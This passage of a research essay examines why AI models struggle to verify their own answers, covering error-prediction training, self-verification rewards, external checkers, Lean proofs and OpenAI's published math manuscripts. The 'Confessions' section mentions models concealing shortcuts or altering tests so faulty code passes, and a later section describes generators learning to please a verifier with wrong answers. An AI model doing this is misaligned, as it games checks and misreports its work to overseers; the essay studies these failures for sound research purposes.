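| Missing knowledge | Usually differ, unless one guess is especially tempting | Comparing separate answers, or rejecting whatever the monitor can't confirm |
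| A learned falsehood | Usually match | A source that doesn't contain the falsehood |

The 60% agreement on the Stanford leaderboard can't be divided precisely among these causes. With only three wrong options, two models will often pick the same one by chance. Test writers also deliberately include tempting wrong answers, so two models could choose the same one without having read the same falsehood.

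Some evidence suggests that difficulty is not the main cause. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, though they describe this analysis as preliminary. It also doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from learned falsehoods, which would require open-ended questions, repeated answers and some record of what the training text contained.

### Why unlearned facts cause errors

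Kalai and colleagues' proof, outlined at the start, uses the model as a classifier of plausible statements, such as one sentence for each possible birthday of a particular person. Suppose that V of these statements are valid and E are errors. If the classifier accepts every statement with a probability above 1/E, and the test is an even mix of statements from the training text and random errors, then

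share of errors generated ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The term δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts 10% of the possible errors, each of those errors has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model generates. If it rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text, a perfectly calibrated model gives 10% of its probability to rejected statements. The valid statements among them have a combined probability of at most V/E, so the rest must belong to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

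Suppose the model has no information about a person's birthday and gives every date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The classifier rejects every date, including the right one, so it misclassifies half of the test. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is also about 99.7%.

The proof assumes that the training text has no errors and that every statement is clearly valid or invalid. The bound is weak if δ is large. A small δ is plausible after initial training, which rewards probabilities that match actual frequencies, but later training can increase it. A model can avoid errors by replying "I don't know", which counts as valid.

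If a fact is missing from the training text, no model trained on that text will have seen it. If two models each lacked 20% of birthdays and their gaps were unrelated, both would lack about 4%. If they had learned from identical text, the figure could be close to 20%. In the covariance formula, this overlap makes g and m high on the same questions.

But the proof does not establish that a model that makes errors will be unable to recognize them. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 60% and spreads the rest evenly over the 364 wrong dates. Each wrong date gets about 0.11%, well below the threshold of 0.27%. The classifier makes no mistakes, although 40% of the model's answers are wrong. (This model is poorly calibrated, with a δ of 0.4, so the formula sets no useful minimum.)

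A classifier can also have a low misclassification rate and still miss every error the model makes. If the model gives the right date half the time and one particular wrong date the other half, the classifier accepts both. Its misclassification rate is only 0.14%, because it correctly rejects the other 363 wrong dates. A test on random errors can therefore make a monitor look much better than it is. Gemma, for example, rejected almost all planted answers from unrelated subjects but accepted most of its own errors.

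### What a model can still catch

A check can add something even if it uses the same training data that produced the error, because a single attempt at an answer uses only part of what the model has learned, and random sampling adds further mistakes. The strongest form of the objection to self-checking, that such a check can't add anything, would be right if the generator used everything it had learned each time it answered.

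Suppose a model answers an ordinary question correctly on 70% of attempts, and its other attempts are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A program runs the model twice on the question and accepts an answer only if both attempts match. Both attempts are right 49% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer 0.9% of the time. About 98% of accepted answers are therefore right, even though both attempts used the same knowledge. However, the program gives no answer about half the time.

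Now suppose that 10% of questions involve a learned falsehood, which the model repeats on 95% of attempts and answers correctly on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 63.5%. Asking twice raises the accuracy of accepted answers to 82%, but 92% of the remaining errors are learned falsehoods. Further attempts would remove most of the other errors but very few of the learned falsehoods.

A different computation that uses the same knowledge may detect some of the remaining errors. A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital might still answer "Canberra" when asked where the Australian parliament meets. A monitor could detect the conflict by prompting the model with the second question. Aletheia's separate verifier and MirageCheck's narrower questions may have helped for the same reason.

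Ron and colleagues' results also count against the strongest form of the objection. The models behind the 48 programs probably learned from much of the same text, yet more than half of the programs made no mistakes. Many of the models could therefore get the geometry right, and a monitor could have found the common fault by testing three points that form an obtuse angle. But the monitor would have had to think of that test, and a programmer or model that overlooks a case when writing a program may also overlook it when testing one.

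Checking an answer with a different computation also fails if the same falsehood affects both computations. A model that has learned a false year of birth from a widely copied biography will probably get the person's age wrong too. If a monitor uses that age to check the year, the two will agree and the monitor will miss the error.

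## Training a model to find its own errors

Training with labels that record which of the model's answers were wrong adds new information, which can reveal errors that a generator and its monitor share. Researchers have taken these labels from answer keys, reference solutions, human experts and, with more risk, the model itself.

### Predicting the loss

The simplest method gives a network a second output that predicts the loss of the first. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019), the second output is a small module connected to several of the network's layers. For each training example, a program calculates the network's loss from the known answer, and the module learns to predict that number. The aim was to find examples on which the network would probably do badly, so that people could label those first. (Models of the prefrontal cortex that predict their own prediction errors rely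 on a similar idea.)

An error predictor needs errors to learn from, and a model makes few errors on examples it has already fitted. Suppose a model gets 30% of new questions wrong but only 0.1% of its training questions. An error predictor trained on those same training questions could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting success, but it would then miss every error on new questions. *DEUP* (2021) therefore trains its error predictor on questions outside the model's training set. If the training set is fixed, this requires holding back some labelled questions from the model's training.

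Even with enough errors to train on, a loss predictor can add only a limited amount of information. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) consider a model that gives a probability p that a statement is true. If the loss is (y − p)², where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the model's own probability implies an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.8.

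Suppose that 80% of the statements a model rates 0.8 are true, but only 60% of those about obscure people are. The average loss on statements about obscure people is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, and a loss predictor could learn to expect this. But the same information would let the developer correct the model's probability for those statements to 0.6. The average loss would then fall to 0.24, which is exactly what a probability of 0.6 implies, so the loss predictor would no longer have an advantage.

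Gollakota and colleagues prove that a loss predictor that improves on the model's own estimate always reveals a group of inputs for which the model is miscalibrated, and that any such group makes a better loss predictor possible. Probabilities near 0.5 are an exception, because the squared loss at 0.5 is 0.25 whether the statement is true or false. In their experiments with several kinds of classifier, loss predictors had a larger advantage over the model's own estimate when the model was worse calibrated, which fits the theory.

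If a second output does much better than the first, the first can still be improved, as is often the case with language models. But a loss predictor that has learned that 40% of a group of statements are false can't identify which ones unless it has information that the model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that adds a doctor's observations to the output of a model that screens X-rays.

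### Training on pairs of answers

Another weakness of a model's probabilities is that a low one can mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or only that there are many good ways to express it. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) try to remove this weakness in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Their method requires two independent answers to each training question, for example from two human experts. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. Johnson and colleagues compare the second task to peeking at someone else's work, which helps only a student who doesn't already know the answer.

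Suppose a model has to predict the toss of a coin from a photograph of the coin. If it recognizes the coin as fair, it predicts heads with a probability of 0.5, and the result of one toss doesn't change its prediction for the next. Now suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and the model can't tell them apart. It still predicts heads with a probability of 0.5 on the first toss. But if that toss lands heads, the probability that the coin favors heads rises to 0.9, so the probability of heads on the second toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

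The measure of missing knowledge for an answer y is

V = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)].

V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 for the unrecognized coins. The second value equals the squared difference between the model's probability of 0.5 and the true frequency of 0.9 or 0.1. When the model is in use, no expert's answer is available, so a program presents the model's own answer as if an expert had given it and measures how much the model's probability for that answer rises.

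Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, V is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones. They use this result to limit how often a system gives answers that the experts would never give. In experiments with artificial language and simple navigation tasks, the method reliably detected false statements and unsafe actions, even though the training data contained none.

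The guarantee requires a calibrated model and independent answers, and independence is hard to get with text from the web. If two pages copied the same source, one would help predict the other even for a model that knew the subject well, and V would be too high. The method also treats the experts' answers as the truth. If nearly all of them wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that learned to give the same answer would have a V close to zero.

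### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train a model to judge in writing whether its own answers are right. In this method, a program scores the model's responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model answers a question from a set with known answers, and a program marks the result as right or wrong. The model then receives the question and its own answer, without the mark, and writes a verdict, usually after some reasoning. The verdict gets a higher score if it matches the mark.

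A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight verdicts on a wrong answer. Two reject it and get a reward of 1, and six accept it and get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each rejection has an advantage of 1.73 and each acceptance has one of −0.58. Training makes the reasoning behind the rejections more likely. If all eight verdicts accept the answer, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

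Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, trained models to solve mathematics problems and verify the solutions in the same process. The verification examples came only from recent training steps, so they reflected the model's current errors. As the model improved, most of the examples were correct solutions, so a model that accepted everything would have earned increasing rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the rewards. If 6 of 8 attempts at a problem are right, accepting a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. Accepting all eight or rejecting all eight then earns a total of 3, while judging all eight correctly earns 6.

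The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math solved 62.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark before training, 81.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 83.6% after training in both skills. Zhang and colleagues then had it and several larger models judge its solutions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their reported accuracy and F1 scores, assuming that 83.6% of the solutions were right.

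| Verifier | Verdicts correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 83.6% | 100% | 100% |
| The trained model | 87.2% | 99% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 96% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0% | 98% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.2% | Almost 100% | 59% |

The trained model performed about as well as GPT-4o, but it accepted roughly three-quarters of its own errors, and its verifier gain was less than 4 points. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters gave correct verdicts on 56.7% of its answers to problems from the 2024 AIME competition. It solved 43% of those problems, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have done about as well.

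These verdicts can still help to choose among several attempts. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem and took a vote that gave more weight to answers the model rated highly. On the 2024 AIME, this raised the smaller model's accuracy to 57.7%, from 52.0% with an ordinary majority vote. Picking the answer rated highest by a separately trained 8-billion-parameter verifier gave only 46.3%. Zhang and colleagues think this verifier did badly because it was trained on other models' solutions, but they tested only one such verifier. On the 2025 AIME, the larger model did better with an ordinary majority vote than with the weighted one.

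### Better answers without better checks

Solving and verifying use much of the same knowledge, so one might expect training in one to improve the other. Chen and colleagues tested this with three Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions, for 1,000 steps each. The judging copies practised on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. All the models then judged solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

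| Verdicts correct | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems did not make them better verifiers, and it made one of them worse. But the asymmetry nearly disappears in the largest model, so these results don't establish that it affects frontier models. The asymmetry may shrink because a capable model can check an answer by solving the problem again. *S²R* (2025) reports that models asked to verify an answer tend to do this. To encourage a more independent check, *S²R* collected training examples from models instructed to verify an answer without re-solving the problem.

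Training in verification had a clearer benefit for solving. Copies trained only to verify solutions solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for copies trained to solve them. They also wrote much shorter solutions, and the largest model used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models recognize when a solution is going wrong and use less text on ineffective checks. For all three models, alternating between the two kinds of training gave higher average accuracy than training only to solve problems.

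Training a model to solve problems and training it to verify its answers use the same answer key, so learning to verify doesn't require any extra facts. Training to verify uses the key to teach the model to recognize its own mistakes. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) combines rewards for solving and verifying in one training process.

### Learning from a reference solution

A right-or-wrong label doesn't show where a solution fails. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) give the model a reference solution to help it locate the error. A model that can't find a missed case in its own reasoning may notice it when comparing that reasoning with the reference.

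One method uses two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the problem, the attempted solution and the reference solution, while the student receives only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a criticism of the attempt, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Training also rewards the student for correct verdicts. After training, the student works without a reference solution.

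Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier by having Qwen3-8B revise its solutions in response to criticism, for up to 20 rounds. On problems that the original model solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy rose to 5.5% with the trained verifier, up to twice the accuracy with the untrained one. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, solved 17.8% of the first set and 2.7% of the second without a verifier.

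The gains were larger on science questions. On those that Qwen3-8B had always answered wrongly, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

Part of the improvement came from better verdicts. The untrained verifier gave successive revisions higher scores while their accuracy stayed flat. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the accuracy of accepted answers was three to five times higher with the trained verifier, and it rose with further rounds. Wu and Raghunathan also supplied correct verdicts in every round to measure the value of the verifiers' comments separately. On the easier set of mathematics problems, the untrained verifier's comments improved accuracy by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2.

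Simpler methods helped much less. Rewarding only the verdict helped slightly, and training the student to copy the teacher's finished criticisms didn't help. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that copying fails because the student practises on the teacher's text and gets no practice continuing from its own text once it departs from the teacher's.

### Checking the criticisms

Reference solutions are rarely available for new proofs, and a verifier can give a bad proof a low score for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, address both problems with labels from human experts. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier wrote a criticism and a score, and earned

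1 − |its score − the expert's score|.

A verifier could get the full reward for a flawed proof by giving it the right score while describing a nonexistent error. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the criticisms as well, and used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Some of this improvement may reflect what the meta-verifier tends to rate highly rather than better criticism.

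The researchers also found that the generator often claimed its own proof was correct when the verifier could easily find flaws in it. They trained it to write an assessment after each proof, with the reward

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-assigned score) × (quality of assessment).

If a proof should score 0, the generator receives no reward when it rates the proof as perfect and 0.24 when it accurately describes the flaws. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the generator gets the most reward by finding and fixing errors before submitting.

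The final model both wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems, it kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts marked its proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real errors in its own proof.

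Wu and Raghunathan got little benefit from rewarding a verifier for the quality of its criticisms. They couldn't obtain the meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2 instead, and their verifier was a much smaller model. Their result therefore doesn't refute Shao and colleagues' approach.

### Confessions

Models can also conceal shortcuts or failures to follow instructions, and OpenAI has trained a version of GPT-5 to report them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model answers a request as usual. A separate message then asks for a confession, in which the model reports how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was unsure about. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, not on the quality of the answer. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that OpenAI used this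 procedure in 25% of the training, alongside ordinary training on tasks.

Separate rewards matter because a single combined reward could teach a model to hide failures that would lower its score. DeepSeekMath-V2 also rewards honest assessments, but its generator still receives a much smaller reward for admitting a flaw than for writing a proof the verifier accepts.

Confessions work best for failures that the model has some record of. If the model changed a test so that faulty code would pass, the change is in its context, and an honest report will reveal it. Honest reporting, like introspection, can't reveal a falsehood that the model learned as true. The training also depends on the judge of honesty, which might reward a plausible but false report if it can't establish what the model did.

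### Tasks without known answers

Most of this research uses mathematics, where a program can easily mark answers. Chen and colleagues' verifiers could judge another model's solutions, but only mathematics problems were used. Zhang and colleagues did not test code or tasks with many actions. Wu and Raghunathan achieved large gains in science by applying the same training method to science questions. This shows that the method works in another subject, but it doesn't show whether a verifier trained on mathematics can check answers in science.

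DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence of transfer to problems without known solutions, because its verifier needs no reference proof when in use. But the verifier first learned from experts' scores on similar competition proofs, and a proof gives a verifier more to check than a bare fact does.

Verdict training on factual questions could still teach some general skills. For example, it could make Gemma 3 27B less lenient when judging its own trivia answers, including on new questions. A model could also learn to give more weight to signs that its recall is uncertain. But a model can't learn Adam Kalai's birthday from being told it was wrong about Australia's capital.

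### Learning to agree on errors

Training a generator and verifier together could make errors harder to detect if the reward depends on the verifier's approval instead of the known answer. The generator would then learn to write answers the verifier accepts, even when they are wrong. A similar problem can arise when a model trains on its own accepted answers.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question are right. If its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, 36% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them should help. If the model has learned a falsehood, however, the verifier might accept 60% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, so only 14% of the accepted answers would be right. If the model matched that percentage after training, and the verifier's acceptance rates stayed the same, three such rounds would leave 7% of the model's answers right.

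Training a model on solutions that it wrote and accepted itself can still help on average. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3 models this way and reports gains of 2.7 and 6.4 points in two comparisons. Even with a higher average, the models could have become more confident in wrong answers to some questions.

Shao and colleagues also replaced human labels with automatic ones in their last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the errors it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of them, the proof was labelled correct. Spot checks showed that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Repeated checks can catch errors that the verifier sometimes detects, but they help little with errors it almost never detects. If each check has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 checks all miss it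 about 4% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they all miss it 94% of the time, and the verifier then trains on a flawed proof labelled correct.

Wu and Raghunathan avoided this problem when they used their trained verifier to improve the generator. They kept the verifier fixed and rewarded the generator only when its final answer matched the known one, so a wrong answer received no reward even if the verifier accepted it. On the easier set of problems, accuracy on the first attempt, before any criticism, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of further training without the verifier did not improve accuracy.

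Checking against known answers prevents a model from earning rewards for agreeing with its own errors, but doesn't ensure that it learns to detect them. Chen and colleagues discarded questions whose sampled answers were all wrong, because they considered them too hard to be useful. Zhang and colleagues' reward for rejecting a wrong answer depends on how many other attempts were right, so it is zero if none were. Both methods therefore leave out self-consistent errors, which a model repeats on every attempt. Wu and Raghunathan could include problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts, because the reference solution contained what the model's attempts lacked.

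## Checks that bring in outside evidence

A reference solution can show a model what its attempts lack, but most questions people ask don't come with one. A monitor can still get information from outside the model by running a program, searching for a source, taking a measurement or using a proof checker. How much outside information it needs depends on whether someone can check the answer without already knowing it.

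### When checking is easier than answering

Suppose a model has to decide which of Ann, Ben and Cara to invite to a meeting, under four rules:

1. Invite Ann or Ben, or both.
2. If Ann comes, Cara must come too.
3. Ben and Cara can't both come.
4. Invite Ann or Cara, or both.

Of the eight possible guest lists, only Ann and Cara satisfies every rule. Finding that list may take several attempts, but checking a proposed list takes four simple tests. If the model proposes Ben alone, the list breaks rule 4, so the checker can reject it without knowing the right one.

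Logicians call this a satisfiability problem. With 30 people there are more than a billion possible lists, but checking one takes only one test per rule. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. Sudoku has the same structure, and its rules forbid repeated digits.

The advantage applies only to some claims. If the model claims that no guest list works, or that only its list works, testing a single list can't confirm the claim.

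Questions of fact usually have no such rules. Someone who doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday can reject 31 February but can't tell which real date is correct. To check the answer, a verifier needs the same fact that the generator needed, or a source that contains it.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers call the difference between producing good answers and recognizing them the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it by how much a verifier's scores could improve a generator's answers. Let f(y|x) be the probability that the generator gives answer y to question x, and let w(x, y) be a weight based on the verifier's score. The reweighted probability is

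f′(y|x) = f(y|x) × w(x, y) / Σ f(y*|x) × w(x, y*),

where the sum covers all possible answers y*. The gap is then

gap = J(f′) − J(f),

where J is the average quality of the answers across all questions. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, w is 1 or 0, and f′ contains only accepted answers.

This measure resembles verifier gain but gives every question equal weight. Verifier B accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 70% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, filtering raises accuracy to 94% on the easy questions and 27% on the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy rises from 37.5% to about 61%, a difference of 23 points. The verifier gain is 43 points, because most accepted answers come from easy questions.

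Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models trained only to predict text. With nearly all the methods tested, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers to mathematics questions. Most models also gained nothing from checking their own answers on tasks that mainly required retrieving information. When one model checked another's answers, the gain grew with the verifier's ability and shrank as the generator improved.

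### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

But a model can sometimes recognize a fact that it can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this difference develops. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a nonexistent disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They then trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences and tested whether the models could supply each fact, accept the correct version and reject a false one.

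All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. Enough training usually closed this gap, but further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to produce the invented facts declined faster than their ability to recognize them.

The researchers also trained the models further on text that replaced some facts with new versions. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. Nothing in the new text marked the old answers as wrong, which is also true of most real updates. A verifier can therefore approve outdated answers that the same model would no longer give.

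Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither supply nor verify facts about obscure events. For better-documented events, they could often verify facts that they couldn't supply, and for the best-documented ones they could do both. More reasoning made little difference to overall accuracy on either task.

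For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people give different scores for a game and one is right, the model would accept only the right score in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in about 2%, and both or neither in the rest.

These rates may be too optimistic for self-verification, because the wrong scores came from the researchers and not from the model itself. If the same rates applied to GPT 5.4's own answers, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right. If it accepted its own errors twice as often as supplied ones, roughly as Gemma 3 27B did with plausible planted answers, the figure would fall to 77%.

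### What each kind of evidence can decide

| Check | What enters | What it decides | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code and tests | The program's actual output | Whether the output is as expected on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
| Searching for sources | Text from outside the model | Whether a source supports the answer | Whether the source is right and up to date |
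| Measuring | A reading of some quantity | Whether the answer fits the reading | Whether the instrument works and measures the relevant quantity |
| Machine-checked proof | The verdict of a program that applies fixed logical rules | Whether a formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement expresses the intended claim |

Tests are often incomplete. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year would pass tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 1900. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, 200 random tests have an 82% chance of missing it.

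A search can supply a fact that both the generator and the verifier lack, but a web page may repeat the same falsehood the model learned. Ten pages that copied one mistaken biography provide no more evidence than the biography itself. Davidson and colleagues add that language models write a growing share of what searches return, and that a model still has to choose among conflicting results. A model that accepts both the old and new versions of a fact could choose the outdated page.

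People can misread sources as well. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A website had listed the problems as "open", but its owner, Thomas Bloom, explained that this meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

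How strongly a measurement counts against a model's answer depends on the measurement's likely error. Suppose a model's output gives the length of a room as 5.0 metres. A reading of 4.6 metres from a tape measure accurate to about a centimetre refutes that answer. If someone paces out the room and gets 4.6 metres, with a typical error of half a metre, the answer could still be right. Precision plays the same role in predictive processing.

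### Planning with an external checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, compares GPT-4's checks of its own answers with checks by a program. It uses three kinds of problem that a program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two connected points have the same colour. In the planning problems, it finds a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks, that leads to a required arrangement.

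GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate request. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, the next prompt included its criticism and the history of earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In the comparison condition, programs judged the solutions instead. The program for arithmetic problems calculated the value of each expression, the one for graph colouring compared the colours of every pair of connected points, and the one for planning simulated each plan.

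Self-verification made the results worse in almost all tests, largely because GPT-4 often rejected valid solutions and replaced them. Checking answers with external programs improved the results substantially. Detailed feedback from these programs often helped no more than just reporting that the answer was wrong. Most of the improvement remained even when GPT-4 received only the original prompt each time, with no feedback or history, until the program accepted an answer.

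Repetition works so well with a reliable checker because only one attempt has to succeed. If a generator solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 54%. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer will return only successful attempts.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later models, such as GPT-5.5 in the *QED* experiment, are better at checking their work. But external checkers are still useful with strong models. For example, Aristotle and Seed-Prover, which write proofs for a computer to check, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

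The checker must test every requirement. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4. A program that tested only whether the result is 24 would also accept 6 × 4, which doesn't use all the given numbers and includes a 6 that isn't one of them.

### Machine-checked proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results according to fixed rules. How convincing an argument sounds doesn't affect the result, so the kernel avoids the main weakness of language models as proof verifiers. But the check applies only to the statement in the code, which may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind.

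A formal statement can differ subtly from the intended one. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. Someone who overlooks this convention can write a formal statement that is false even though the intended one is true. A statement can also become too easy to prove if its assumptions accidentally contradict one another, because any conclusion then follows from them. Lean's kernel will correctly accept such a proof, even though it doesn't show that the intended statement is true.

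*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 2,615 mathematical statements written in Lean, of which 1,029 are unsolved problems. Contributors have corrected 291 faulty formal statements so far. Some were mistranslations, some left out conditions that mathematicians usually take for granted, and some copied a mistake in the original text.

Reviewers who are experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics examine every contribution. Automated provers then try both to prove and to disprove the statements. When they succeed, they have usually found a faulty statement rather than made a discovery. The project therefore requires a person to inspect any proof of an unsolved problem, even after Lean has accepted it.

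A correct formal statement still doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and both of its factors are non-negative for these values of x. They asked the model to translate the faulty proof into Lean. It produced a valid proof with the correct factorization, so the theorem passed the check although the original argument was wrong.

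They found a similar mismatch in a major result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The paper claims one bound that requires information about four additional derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires five, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different arguments to establish different bounds.

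Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The mismatch may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters more to mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper.

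*Unit* (2026) proposes making this kind of comparison easier by organizing a formal proof to match a detailed written one, with a separate formal declaration for each lemma or step. A reader could then compare each declaration with its written counterpart, though the program would still not certify that they match.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and OpenAI promises more of them. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

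OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

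The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody had checked all the others. A sign error that breaks an argument would normally stop a faithful Lean translation from passing. But a model could also repair such an error during translation and leave it in the manuscript, as the polynomial example shows.

Reports of how many results had formal proofs also vary. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third for the original release. In late November, Infobae reported about 42% of the main results, based on OpenAI's repository. The difference may come from later additions or different ways of counting, but by either count more than half of the results had no formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors,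 possibly serious ones.

Asking another language model is a poor substitute for outside evidence. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the manuscripts, it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". The model may have correctly detected an error or wrongly rejected a valid result, and we can't tell which from its verdict alone.

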